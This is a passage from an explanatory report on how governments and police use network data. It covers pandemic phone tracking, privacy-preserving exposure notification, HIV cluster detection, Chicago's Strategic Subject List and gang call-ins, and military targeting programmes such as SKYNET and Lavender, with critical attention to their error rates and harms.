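In *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020), Israel's Supreme Court accepted the phone-tracking order as an emergency measure but ruled that the government could not continue the tracking without legislation. Journalists could refuse to be tracked and answer a human tracer's questions instead, because a list of a reporter's contacts may expose sources. One of the three justices added that any future law should keep the tracking data out of criminal investigations and trials.

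Parliament then passed a temporary law, and the dispute returned to court. In March 2021, six of seven justices limited the tracking to patients who did not cooperate with human tracers, according to *The legality of using surveillance technology*, from Israel's mission in Geneva. By then, the Jerusalem Post reported, the health ministry was relying less on the agency, whose involvement had fallen from 40–60% of the time to about 10%.

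Two months after that ruling, the Shin Bet used the same technology during violent clashes in Jerusalem. It texted people it believed had taken part, telling them in Arabic, "We will hold you accountable." Civil rights lawyers estimate that hundreds of people received the message, and Burke and colleagues found that some of them only lived or worked nearby. The agency told a court that all the recipients were under credible suspicion. Israel's attorney general later upheld the use of the technology but conceded that some messages had gone to the wrong people.

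Burke and colleagues do not report that the agency went back to patients' tracing records. It had its own access to phone data, so a rule against sharing health records would not have prevented the messages.

Chinese officials had even less need to request data, because the health app itself controlled movement. A red code kept people at home and off trains. In June 2022, bank customers who travelled to Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, to protest about frozen accounts found that their codes had turned red, in at least one case despite a negative test. A government inquiry found that 1,317 people, many of whom had planned to protest, had received red codes.

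### Matching contacts on the phone

Police cannot demand a contact network that nobody has assembled. In April 2020, a group of mostly European researchers published a design called DP-3T, short for Decentralised Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing. Apple and Google released a similar system, known as exposure notification, the following month. Suppose that Heather and Ike from the kite network both use it:

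1. Heather's phone generates a random secret key every day and stores it.
2. From that key, it computes a series of short codes and broadcasts them over Bluetooth, switching to a new one every 10 to 20 minutes. Without the key, nobody can tell that two codes came from the same phone.
3. Ike's phone stores the codes it receives, along with the signal strength, which is a rough guide to distance. It doesn't learn whose codes they are.
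4. Heather tests positive. If she agrees, her phone uploads its keys for the past two weeks to a server, with proof from the health authority that the test was real.
5. Every user's phone regularly downloads the keys of all infected users and recomputes their codes. In Apple and Google's system, one key produces 144 codes, one for every ten minutes of the day, so two weeks of keys produce about 2,000.
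6. Ike's phone compares these codes with the ones it has stored. If it finds enough matches at close range, it warns him.

The server receives Heather's keys but no record that she met Ike. Fernando and Garth might get warnings too, but no computer would have a record that they and Ike had all met the same person. In the simplest version of DP-3T, phones computed each day's key from the previous one. Apple and Google's system generates a new random key every day, which makes it harder to follow an infected person from one day to the next. Ike could still guess who was infected if he had met only one person that week.

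This meant that health authorities could not telephone Ike, check whether he stayed at home, or see that several patients had caught the virus at the same party. They also could not use the app to trace backwards to the person who infected Heather, although backward tracing is one of the best ways to find people with many contacts.

Singapore rejected the Apple and Google system because its contact tracers needed to know when, where and from whom a patient had caught the virus. Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, explained in *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Skype Interview* (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2020) that following the whole chain was the only way to find carriers without symptoms. Detectives can use a record of those details to answer similar questions.

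The design also protected only the data that passed through it. Germany's official warning app used exposure notification, but venues still had to register their guests, and the Mainz investigators got their 21 names from those registers.

### HIV clusters

HIV surveillance can't happen only on patients' phones, because health departments need to know who is infected so they can offer treatment. It also produces a different kind of network, based on similarities between viruses.

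HIV mutates quickly, so when someone in the United States is diagnosed, a laboratory usually sequences part of the virus's genetic code to find out which drugs will work. Laboratories report these sequences to health departments, which send them without names to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. Since 2018 the CDC has required the health departments it funds to look for clusters in the sequences.

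The software compares every pair of sequences and calculates the share of positions at which they differ, corrected for repeated mutations. It draws a tie between two people if the difference is below a threshold. To find recent and rapid spread, the CDC uses a threshold of 0.5%, or about five differences per thousand positions. Suppose Andre's virus differs from Beverley's by 0.3%, Beverley's from Carol's by 0.4%, and Andre's from Carol's by 0.7%. The software ties Andre to Beverley and Beverley to Carol, so all three are in one cluster, although Andre and Carol have no direct tie.

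This is similarity scoring, even though the diagram looks like a map of sexual contacts or shared needles. If Andre and Beverley have similar viruses, either may have infected the other. A third person may also have infected both, or the virus may have passed between them through someone who has never been tested. The dates of diagnosis don't show which of these happened, because people can live with HIV for years without knowing it. Beverley has the most ties in this cluster, but that doesn't mean she infected anyone.

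More detailed sequencing can suggest who infected whom, but it is wrong too often to settle an individual case. It is better at ruling out a suspect, since very different viruses in two people are strong evidence against recent transmission between them.

Health agencies defend cluster detection as a way to notice outbreaks that interviews would miss. Officials can then offer testing, treatment and preventive drugs to people in and around a fast-growing cluster. Unlike the participants in the Harvard and Honduras studies, these patients gave blood for their own treatment and haven't consented to the health department reusing the results.

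Many people with HIV and their advocates object to this, largely because of criminal law. More than half of US states have laws that specifically punish people with HIV for exposing others, and some of these laws apply even if nobody was infected. Critics fear that prosecutors will demand the sequences and that patients will therefore avoid testing or care. In 2022 the Presidential Advisory Council on HIV/AIDS, which advises the US health secretary, called on the CDC to change its approach in response to concerns about consent and prosecution.

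Prosecutors have used HIV sequences in court. In the best-known American case, a Louisiana jury convicted a doctor of attempted murder in 1998 for injecting a former partner with infected blood. Scientists had compared the victim's virus with that of one of the doctor's patients, using samples that investigators obtained for the case rather than surveillance data.

Under many of the exposure laws, a prosecutor may not need a sequence, because the charge depends on whether the defendant knew about the infection and told a partner. An ordinary record of the diagnosis can prove that the defendant knew. Federal law protects the CDC's copies of surveillance data from release for use in prosecutions, but those copies have no names. State and local health departments hold the names, and whether a court can order them to hand over a file depends on the state.

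## How did police adopt network models of gun violence?

Police could apply epidemiology to shootings without health records, because their own arrest records already link people arrested together. Sociologists found that gunshot victims cluster in these networks, and some began to study shootings as if they were a contagious disease. Chicago's police used this research in two ways. They scored individuals by their ties to homicide victims, which had no detectable effect on violence. They also took part in a programme that warned whole gangs and offered their members help, and this programme may have reduced shootings.

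### Co-arrest networks

*Policing the Connected World* (Papachristos and Sierra-Arévalo, 2018), a guide for police that the US Justice Department funded, explains how to turn arrest records into a network. Each record pairs a person with an arrest, and an analyst draws a tie between people who share an arrest. If police arrest Andre, Beverley and Carol for stealing a car together, each of them gets a tie to the other two. Adding records of gunshot injuries then shows where in the network the victims are.

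In one high-crime Boston community, 85% of gunshot victims belonged to a co-arrest network of 763 people, about 5% of residents. In Chicago, 70% of people who survived a gunshot wound over five years belonged to a network that made up roughly the same share of the population. In another Chicago study, a person's chance of being shot rose by 57% with each tie closer they were to a victim.

These networks contain only the ties that police recorded. Two close friends have no tie if officers never arrested them together, and a neighbourhood with more patrols will produce more ties. Papachristos and Sierra-Arévalo warn that the data reproduces the racial biases of police stops and misses unreported crimes. Part of the concentration of gun violence in these networks also comes from the arrests rather than the ties, since everyone in a co-arrest network has been arrested, unlike most other residents.

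Some kinds of violence also create few links between people to trace. *Victims, offenders and victim-offender overlaps of knife crime* linked offenders to victims in police records from Thames Valley, England, and found that 78% of the offenders had only one victim and 73% of the victims had only one offender.

### Contagion or shared circumstances?

The best-known attempt to model shootings as an epidemic appeared in 2017. Green, Horel and Papachristos, in *Modeling Contagion Through Social Networks to Explain and Predict Gunshot Violence*, used Chicago police records from 2006 to 2014. They built a co-arrest network and studied its largest connected piece, which contained 138,163 people, 9,773 of them gunshot victims. Their model, called a Hawkes process, treats each shooting as something that temporarily makes others more likely:

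rate of shootings = background rate + sum, over earlier shootings, of a boost that fades with time and distance

Green and colleagues attributed 63% of the shootings they studied to contagion. Half of these victims were shot within 83 days after the person who had supposedly "infected" them.

Contagion is hard to tell apart from shared circumstances. Suppose someone shoots Heather, and someone shoots Ike two months later. The first shooting may have led to the second, through retaliation or because Ike started carrying a gun. But Heather and Ike may belong to a gang in the middle of a feud, which would have endangered each of them whatever happened to the other. The background rate in the model rose and fell with the seasons, so a danger that a group of friends shared for a few months could look like transmission. The researchers simulated such explanations and concluded that they were not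 enough to produce the pattern. Shared circumstances could still account for part of the 63%.

*Is Gun Violence Contagious?* (Loeffler and Flaxman, 2016) fitted the same type of model to the physical distances between shootings. It used 9,410 shootings that acoustic sensors had recorded in Washington, D.C., over three years, including many that nobody reported to the police. Earlier shootings appeared to have triggered only 13% of them, mostly within about ten minutes and 126 metres. This pattern looks more like people firing back in a single gunfight than like an epidemic.

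The two results don't directly contradict each other. A sensor detects gunfire but not who fired or who was hit, so it can't connect a shooting to an act of revenge across town. Loeffler and Flaxman's model also had only one time scale, so a strong ten-minute pattern could hide a weaker one that takes months.

The disagreement matters more for prevention than for prediction. Someone with ties to several victims is at high risk under either explanation. But if 63% of shootings result from earlier ones, the average chain has 2.7 shootings, so preventing the first would also prevent an average of 1.7 others. If the figure is 13%, the average chain has only 1.15 shootings, and preventing the first would prevent an average of 0.15 others.

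Even for prediction, the network helped only to a degree. Green and colleagues ranked everyone by risk for each day of the study. The top 1%, about 1,380 people, included 4.3% of victims when the ranking used demographics, 5.3% when it used contagion, and 6.5% when it used both. The combined ranking was several times better than chance, but more than 93% of the people who were shot were still outside the top 1%.

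Green and colleagues wanted cities to offer the people at highest risk social services, "not additional police surveillance". Green told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the study had modelled who was getting shot rather than who was shooting, which made the findings more useful for public health.

### The first Strategic Subject List

By then Chicago's police had been using a simpler network model for four years. In March 2013 the department issued the first version of its Strategic Subject List, which researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology had developed with federal money. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated it for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The model estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim from two numbers:

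- **First-degree links:** how many people the person had been arrested with who later died by homicide.
- **Second-degree links:** how many later homicide victims had been arrested with one of the person's co-arrestees.

The model counted links from the past five years and gave recent ones more weight. Each additional link raised the score by more than the one before. For people with many links, the formula produced risks thousands of times the general public's. Saunders and colleagues thought this was probably a statistical artefact. The developers capped the scores at "500+".

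This is association scoring, with homicide victims as the seeds. The total number of people someone had been arrested with did not count.

Each of the city's police districts was supposed to receive the names of its 20 highest scorers, plus anyone at the cap. Headquarters then revised the selection using its own intelligence, so the final 426 people were not simply the highest scorers. District commanders received no specific instructions on how to use the names. Most told officers to visit the people on the list or to approach them if they saw them. Saunders and colleagues watched 48 presentations at the department's regular performance meetings, and more than two-thirds did not mention the list.

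The department would not assign people to the list at random, so the evaluators compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Over the following year, being on the list made no detectable difference to a person's chance of being killed or shot. Homicides in the city fell, but the decline had begun before the list existed.

People on the list had more contact with the police than the matched group and were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate is based on nine arrests among people on the list and five in the matched group. The extra contact did not explain the difference in arrests. The department's explanation was that officers investigating a shooting looked through the list for suspects. If so, police had turned a forecast of who would be killed into a list of possible shooters, which required no new data.

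Only three people on the list died by homicide that year, so the evaluation could not have detected a moderate effect on killings. A more basic problem is that the forecast missed almost all of the victims. The figures below, from Saunders and colleagues, cover all 405 homicides in Chicago in the year after the list came out.

| Group | People | Homicide victims | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
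| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Linked to an earlier victim but not on the list | 17,754 | 64 | 0.4% |
| Arrest record but no link | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% |
| No arrest record | about 2 million | 85 | less than 0.01% |

The links did indicate danger, since people with a link who were not on the list died at about 12 times the rate of other people with arrest records. But the list included less than 1% of the victims, and more than 99% of the people on it survived the year. Expanding it to everybody with a link would have produced a list of about 18,000 names that still missed five out of six victims.

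### From 426 people to almost 400,000

The main source for the model's later history is the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The department received $3.8 million in federal grants and went through six versions of the model. The later versions predicted whether a person would be a victim or offender in a shooting within 18 months. They scored everyone Chicago police had arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offence. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score.

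By version 5, the score no longer used co-arrests. It drew on a person's age at their latest arrest, their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, the times they had been shot or assaulted, their recent trend in criminal activity and their supposed gang membership. This made it a similarity score rather than an association score. After the city released the data without names, Posadas (2017) found in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?* that age alone accounted for roughly 89% of the variation in scores.

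Police said they paid closer attention to anyone scoring 250 or more. According to Posadas, more than 287,000 people were above that level, in a city with about 12,000 officers. *EBK* (2024), a study of gangs on Chicago's South Side, cites an estimate that the list covered more than half of the city's Black men in their twenties. The Inspector General noted that the demographics of people with scores reflected those of arrests.

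The later versions may have been better at identifying the people at highest risk. The developers reported that 29% of the 400 highest scorers were involved in gun violence within 18 months. But if detectives used the list to look for suspects, some of those people may have been counted as involved partly because they were on it. Neither the department nor RAND evaluated versions 2 to 5.

As the list grew, police found more uses for it. They used scores to help decide who received a "custom notification", a visit that combined a warning with an offer of social services. After such a visit, a person could face harsher charges if police arrested them again, even if they had never been convicted of anything. Scores could also count toward selection for a programme of tougher prosecution. In March 2015, officers began including scores in arrest reports.

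Any officer could look up a score, and the department did not monitor who did. The county sheriff had access to the scores under a 2015 agreement, prosecutors sometimes received them with case records, and e-mails to the mayor's office sometimes noted whether the people involved in a shooting had a score. Senior staff nevertheless told the Inspector General that no outside agency had access. Many of the scores were out of date because the department did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019.

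The department shut the programme down on November 1, 2019. The Chicago Office of Inspector General describes the circumstances but gives no official reason. The federal grant had ended a month earlier, and the department had made no plan to pay for the work itself. It had not obtained the model from the Illinois Institute of Technology, so it could not have produced new scores on its own. The Inspector General does not mention a court order or a legal ban on crime prediction. The department continued the custom notifications but chose whom to visit in other ways.

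### Warning gangs instead of scoring people

Chicago had meanwhile tried a different approach, a group violence strategy that began in August 2010 and was based on a Boston programme from the 1990s. The strategy worked with gang factions, the small neighbourhood crews into which Chicago's large gangs had splintered. *Changing the Street Dynamic* (Papachristos and Kirk, 2015) evaluated the strategy.

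The organisers first mapped the factions in what they called a gang audit. They brought police officers and others who knew the local gangs together around a large map and asked them which factions existed, where they were based and who was fighting whom. They used the answers to build a network in which each node was a faction and each tie was a dispute. In one district, they identified 35 active factions and 50 disputes. An officer who knew one feud well could now see how it was connected to others.

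The team then invited members of factions involved in current shootings to an hour-long meeting, known as a call-in, in a public place such as a park building or library. Most attendees were on probation or parole. Police and prosecutors told them that the next shooting by anyone in their faction would bring legal pressure on the whole group. Relatives of homicide victims asked them to stop, and social services offered help with jobs, housing and drug treatment. The organisers looked for people with enough standing to carry the message back to their friends. By the end of 2013, 438 people from 149 of the city's 858 known factions had attended.

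Network analysis had a limited role in this. The team chose factions by judgement, not by an algorithm, and checked its information with detectives and community contacts. The chosen factions had fewer open disputes than the others, on average three compared with nearly six, but had been involved in more shootings. Ranking factions by degree in the network of disputes would therefore have produced a different list, partly because several Latino gangs had many rivals but rarely shot at them.

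Papachristos and Kirk matched 148 of these factions with similar ones that had not attended. In the following year, the factions that attended were involved in 23% fewer shootings than the matched factions, and their members were victims in 32% fewer. The evidence for both results is weak. One-tailed tests, which count only a reduction as evidence, gave p-values of 0.10 and 0.038. Shootings by known members did not measurably change, although police never identify many shooters.

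Even after matching, the chosen factions had been involved in about 20% fewer shootings than the comparison factions in the five years before the programme. That difference was not statistically significant, but it was almost as large as the overall reduction the study attributes to the meetings.

Results from other cities make a real effect more plausible. Papachristos and Kirk cite a review of similar programmes in which 10 of 11 appeared to reduce crime, although these studies also compared groups that were not randomly assigned. In New Haven, Connecticut, an audit found 52 active groups, only 21 of which were in conflict with another group. According to Papachristos and Sierra-Arévalo, gang shootings there fell by 73% after the call-ins began.

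This doesn't show that network analysis caused the improvement, because the strategy differed from the Strategic Subject List in several ways. It addressed groups rather than individuals, used current knowledge rather than old arrests, and included a plan for what to say and offer. Saunders and colleagues could not tell whether the list had failed because the idea was wrong or because nobody had decided what to do with the names.

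It also meant that a person could face police pressure for something another member of their faction had done. The shooting figures do not include this harm, and activists objected to it from the first meeting.

### Gang labels and central offenders

Both Chicago programmes relied on police records of who belonged to which gang. Version 5 of the Strategic Subject List labelled 64,947 people as confirmed gang members, 16.3% of those with a score. But one district commander told the Inspector General that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought that all of them were. Police later dropped the gang label from the model because, Posadas reports, it "wasn't very good at predicting involvement in shootings".

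Network analysis can spread such labels to more people. Papachristos and Sierra-Arévalo describe an analysis in Stockton, California, that began with two known members of a gang faction, then added everyone arrested with them and everyone arrested with those people. None of the people added were known gang members, yet two of them had more ties than one of the original pair, and one of these two held a whole section of the network together. The analysts concluded that the gang was not a neat hierarchy. But if police treated these ties as evidence of membership, they would count more than 40 people as gang members instead of two.

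Chicago police also adopted a version of this chaining, which flagged people within two hops of a shooting or homicide victim as potential victims themselves. Shaabani, Aleali and colleagues (2015) tried to improve on a similar rule in *Early Identification of Violent Criminal Gang Members*. One co-author worked for the Chicago Police Department, and the team was preparing to use the method in real operations. Unlike the Strategic Subject List, their method used centrality. It combined degree, closeness and betweenness with details of past offences, for example by counting only co-arrestees who had committed violent crimes.

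The team tested the program on 9,373 people from three years of gang-related arrests. With the whole network available, it had a precision of 89% and a recall of 78%. Police making a prediction don't yet have the ties that later arrests will reveal, so the researchers also ran a test that added arrests in the order they happened. Both figures fell, but precision was still more than twice that of the existing police method, and recall more than three times. The program was also meant to identify people who would commit violence, whereas the two-hop rule came from research on who would be shot.

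Researchers have since started to map gangs without police records. *EBK* used crowd-sourced social media data to study how local gang affiliations shape personal networks and violence in Chicago. *Enhancing Gun Violence Surveillance with Endemic-Epidemic Modeling* (2026) applies an epidemiological model to shootings in Washington, D.C. It also reports that the national rate of gun homicide fell from 6.36 per 100,000 people in 2021 to 4.3 in 2025. Given that decline, a city that began a new policing programme in 2021 would probably have seen fewer killings even if the programme had no effect.

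## How have armies and intelligence agencies chosen targets from networks?

Armies and intelligence agencies have used network methods to decide whom to watch, capture or kill. American military manuals have recommended centrality measures since 2006, but the best-documented operations did not depend on them. US troops found Saddam Hussein by tracking down his relatives and bodyguards in a series of raids. The US National Security Agency (NSA) searched millions of phone records for people who behaved like known couriers, and Israeli officers have described a similar search in Gaza.

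### Mapping the September 11 hijackers

Intelligence agencies mapped networks long before soldiers learned about centrality. Roberts and Everton trace the practice to the Second World War in *Strategies for Combating Dark Networks*. Analysts then studied who called whom, in what order, when and for how long. This technique, called traffic analysis, can work even if nobody can decode the messages. In the mid-1960s Ralph McGehee, a CIA officer, introduced surveys of Thai villages that used family and community ties to identify secret members of the Communist Party. Britain's security service, MI5, used traffic analysis against the Irish Republican Army in the 1980s and 1990s. Traffic analysis and village surveys both produce the kind of map that contact chaining requires.

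After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Valdis Krebs, a consultant who normally mapped project teams in companies, drew the best-known public map of a terrorist network. He took the data for *Mapping Networks of Terrorist Cells* (Krebs, 2002) from major newspapers, which were reporting new names and connections almost daily. He assigned the strongest ties to hijackers who had lived, studied or trained together, weaker ties to those who had travelled or attended meetings together, and the weakest to those connected by a single financial transaction.

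When Krebs counted only long-standing ties, the average distance between two of the 19 hijackers was 4.75 steps. Many men on the same flight were more than two steps apart. Messages travel slowly through such a network, but a captured member can betray few others. Temporary meetings, including one in Las Vegas, added six ties and cut the average distance to 2.79.

Krebs then added accomplices who had supplied money and skills, and computed centralities for 37 people. Mohamed Atta, the ringleader, came first on degree and closeness, but another hijacker, Nawaf Alhazmi, had the highest betweenness. A later version, *Uncloaking Terrorist Networks*, mapped 62 people, and Atta led on all three measures. Alhazmi fell to fourth on betweenness, while Zacarias Moussaoui, whom American authorities had arrested before the attacks, rose from a score of zero to third place. The rankings changed only because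 Krebs had read more news, and he warned in both versions that one new name or tie could change who ranked first.

A central place on the map did not prove guilt either. Lotfi Raissi, an Algerian pilot living in Britain, had a higher closeness score than 12 of the 19 hijackers in the 37-person version of the map. In 2002 a London judge dismissed the American extradition case against him, having received no evidence that he was involved in terrorism.

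Krebs could draw the map because the 19 hijackers' names were known after the attacks. Investigators could then look up each man's flatmates, bank transfers and phone calls. Before the attacks, they would first have had to notice the group. The men's strongest ties came from school, family and training camps in Afghanistan. They seldom used those ties in America, where they also kept away from outsiders. Krebs thought network analysis had so far been used more successfully to prosecute crimes than to prevent them.

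The CIA knew of two of the seeds, Alhazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar. Both had attended an al-Qaeda planning meeting in Malaysia in January 2000, and the agency failed to tell the FBI when they returned to the United States, according to *Emerging Trends in Social Network Analysis of Terrorism and Counterterrorism*. On Krebs's map, every hijacker was within two steps of these two men, so two-hop chaining would have reached all 19.

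That is easier to see in hindsight, because many of the ties came to light only after the attacks, when, as Lawfare describes, agencies pieced together the hijackers' contacts and movements. Chaining would also have brought in landlords, classmates and neighbours, whom Krebs had no reason to include. His map can't show how many names investigators would have had to check, or whether the plotters would have stood out among them.

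### The search for Saddam Hussein

When Saddam Hussein went into hiding in 2003, the US military had a list of his 55 most-wanted officials, which it printed on playing cards. Capturing them did not bring the military closer to him, because his political organisation had scattered when the regime fell. According to the U.S. Army, analysts turned instead to five families who had known him since his youth. Slate's *Searching for Saddam* (2010) describes how he relied on his extended family for protection.

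Brian Reed was the operations officer of the brigade that searched for Saddam around his home town, Tikrit. In *Formalizing the Informal* (2006), he writes that the brigade's diagram began with four names that kept recurring in interrogation reports. Within a week it had more than a hundred names, and within a month it filled a sheet of paper three feet square. Analysts gave people titles such as "chief of staff" or "personal secretary", based on what they seemed to be doing for the insurgency rather than on their former jobs. According to the Defense Intelligence Agency, Eric Maddox, an interrogator with a special operations team, built another diagram by questioning bodyguards, drivers and cooks.

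One battalion's intelligence officer kept names in an Excel file and drew the links by hand in PowerPoint. The battalion had started with an official blacklist of several hundred people, but one supposedly dangerous operative on it turned out to be a 12-year-old boy. The battalion's commander told Slate that analysts had garbled Iraqi names, which include the names of a man's father and grandfather as well as his family and home town. This was a failure of record linkage (deciding whether two records belong to the same person), which no centrality measure can correct. Once the analysts understood the naming system, a full name gave them part of a family tree.

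Each raid produced information for the next. In December 2003, soldiers caught a man from one of the key families who was among the 20 people Saddam trusted most, according to Deseret News' *Family ties led to capture* (2003). He led them to the farm where Saddam was hiding in a hole.

This was contact chaining, with officers judging at each step whom to pursue. Reed computed centralities only afterwards, for a doctorate in sociology. His network had 214 people, only 23 of them directly tied to Saddam, and contained 1% of all possible ties. The "chief of staff" had the highest degree, and Saddam had the highest betweenness. Saddam's ranking is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because the soldiers hunting him had built the map around him.

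Marc Sageman, a terrorism researcher and former CIA officer, told Slate that relationships within terrorist groups change too fast for a diagram to stay accurate. He thought network analysis might help to explain a group after the event but doubted its value on the battlefield. Saddam's network was unusually well suited to this method because he had formed his ties over decades and could not easily replace them. However, chaining later helped to find Osama bin Laden. According to The Intercept, the CIA used phone calling patterns to track one of his couriers to the house in Pakistan where bin Laden was living.

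### Centrality in military manuals

General David Petraeus recruited Reed to help write an appendix on social network analysis for the U.S. Army's new counterinsurgency manual, *Counterinsurgency* (2006). The manual cites Reed's dissertation when it uses the capture of Saddam as an example, although nobody had needed a centrality score to capture him.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff went further in Joint Publication 3-25, *Countering Threat Networks* (December 2016). They advise that a person's number of links can indicate their importance, and that network analysis can identify people whose removal would greatly change the network. But they also warn that the strength of a link is a qualitative judgement with no absolute scale, and that gathering intelligence on every member of an operational network is extremely difficult. In a passage that cogecog's *Mapping Networked Organizations* reproduces,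 they describe the choice of key people as "largely influenced by subjective judgment". Degree, closeness, betweenness and eigenvector scores can highlight "possible positions of importance, influence, or prominence".

A high score is therefore a reason to look more closely at someone. It doesn't show that the person leads the group or even belongs to it, because analysts decide whom to put on the diagram before they calculate anything. It also doesn't show what would happen if the person were removed. According to the Army's 2023 targeting manual, which cogecog also quotes, leading a cell may not be a good enough reason to target someone, and planners should first ask how much losing the leader would hurt the cell and how long it would take to replace them.

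The manuals define ties more loosely. The 2014 edition of the counterinsurgency manual gives six examples, most of which are real relationships, such as kinship, friendship or having spoken to each other. But one is being very similar, for instance by having the same tattoo, street or profession, which doesn't show that two people have had any contact.

Roberts and Everton, who taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School, agree with critics that it would be dangerous and irresponsible to act on incomplete network data. They complain that the literature assumes that the next step after mapping a hidden network is to capture or kill its most important members. In their view, centrality scores can suggest options, including rehabilitation and rebuilding institutions, but should not determine which one a commander chooses.

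The American armed forces have since found other uses for these measures. *Analyzing Key Communicators* (Wingate, Gerik and Benson, 2022) uses network analysis, including the four standard centralities, to help psychological operations units choose people who could persuade a community. Health agencies do something similar when they recruit peer leaders. The Marine Corps Association (2025) reports that American forces first adopted network analysis to target terrorist and bomb-making cells. Network analysis now also appears in 2024 manuals on influencing foreign audiences and on joint targeting, and in a 2023 edition of *Countering Threat Networks*.

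### SKYNET and the base rate

The NSA took a different approach to finding al-Qaeda's couriers. In 2015 The Intercept published two 2012 presentations, leaked by Edward Snowden, about a program called SKYNET. Analysts had phone numbers for a handful of known couriers and wanted to find other people who used their phones similarly. They searched records from about 55 million phones in Pakistan for signs such as trips between particular cities, frequent changes of SIM card, or a phone that only received calls.

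This is similarity scoring. The features included some information about a phone's contacts, but the analysts deliberately did not follow chains of contacts outward from the known couriers. The NSA did follow such chains in its domestic call-records programme.

They tested the program on seven known couriers. They hid one courier's phone from it, trained it on the other six, and checked whether it could pick out the hidden phone from 100,000 random Pakistani phones, which they assumed did not belong to targets. They repeated this for each courier. The table shows the false alarm rate, the share of random phones wrongly flagged, when the program was set to find half of the couriers. The last column applies that rate to all 55 million phones.

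| Version of the program | False alarm rate | Phones wrongly flagged among 55 million |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for phones close to the couriers' average behaviour | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest with more training data | 0.008% | 4,400 |

The additional training data, which came from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", reduced the false alarm rate to 0.008%. That rate would still mean 4,400 false alarms among 55 million phones.

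The precision depends on how many couriers there were. If 100 of the phones belonged to couriers, the best version would find 50 of them and wrongly flag about 4,400 others, so its precision would be about 1.1%. With 1,000 couriers, it would be about 10%. There would have to be roughly 8,800 couriers for even half of the flagged phones to belong to couriers.

The error rates are uncertain. The 50% recall is based on only seven couriers. The 0.008% false alarm rate corresponds to just eight phones in a sample of 100,000, so by chance alone the true number of false alarms could be anywhere from about 2,000 to 9,000. The number of people wrongly flagged would be somewhat lower, because some people have more than one phone.

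The NSA did not have to pursue every phone above the threshold. Analysts found that the agency was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones, while a random selection of 500 would have included fewer than one monitored phone on average. This overlap shows only that the program's scores matched the agency's existing suspicions, and some of the training data came from the agency's own reports. The analysts nevertheless took it as a sign that the program was working.

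One of the top matches was probably a journalist. Among phones that travelled between Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring one was a phone that the analysts linked to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed bin Laden several times. A slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied. A reporter who regularly travels to meet militants may well move and make calls as a courier would. The suspicion probably did not start with SKYNET, since Zaidan already had a number on a terrorist watch list. The NSA declined to tell The Intercept why he was on the list.

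The slides do not show that a SKYNET score ever led to a drone strike. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of who contacted whom, when and where. Other leaked documents show that the United States identified many drone targets partly through such records. Neither his remark nor those documents show whether SKYNET contributed.

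### Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published *Lavender*, an article by the journalist Yuval Abraham about a system of the same name that the Israeli army used in Gaza after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender gave most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system learned the characteristics of known militants from surveillance data and then looked for the same characteristics in everyone else.

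Abraham takes examples of such characteristics from a book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. They include changing phones every few months, moving house often, and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Using the first two to score people is similarity scoring, and using the third is association scoring. Abraham's account does not mention ranking people by centrality.

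According to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army approved its widespread use about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and judged 90% of them correct. Officers then often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. Those it wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a militant's old phone. The officers also said that early in the war the army was willing to kill 15 to 20 civilians in a strike on a single junior militant.

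The army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and that commanders assessed the expected harm to civilians before each strike.

The Guardian then reported on a 2023 talk that is hard to reconcile with the first denial. In it, the head of Unit 8200's artificial intelligence centre described using machine learning to find unknown members of a militant group by examining the close circles of known members and ranking the results. The talk supports the officers' account of the method, but it doesn't show how carefully people checked the names during the war or how many strikes followed from a Lavender score. No outsider has tested the system, so the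 90% figure rests on the officers' description of an internal check.

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that, as of May, an Israeli military intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. The army said the figures were incorrect. Even if they are right, they don't measure Lavender's accuracy, because a strike on a correctly identified militant can also kill people nearby.

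If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. That would be a false alarm rate of about 0.16% across Gaza's population, almost the same as the 0.18% of SKYNET's first random forest. Lavender's precision would be 90%, while that version of SKYNET's was probably well below 1%, mainly because militants made up a far larger share of Gaza's population than couriers did of Pakistan's phone users. But the 90% also depends on how the army defined a militant. One officer told Abraham that the number of people marked kept changing with the definition, and that a broader definition added police officers and civil defence workers.

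## Does removing central people break up a network?

Losing a central person usually disrupts a network for a while but often doesn't destroy it. In simulated epidemics, vaccinating hubs works partly because nobody reorganises in response. But criminal and armed groups recruit replacements, form new ties and change how they communicate, and the removal can win them sympathisers. Studies of militant groups disagree about how much killing or capturing a leader achieves. Much of the other evidence comes from simulations, whose results depend on what the researchers assume about people's reactions.

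### Why the vaccination result may not carry over

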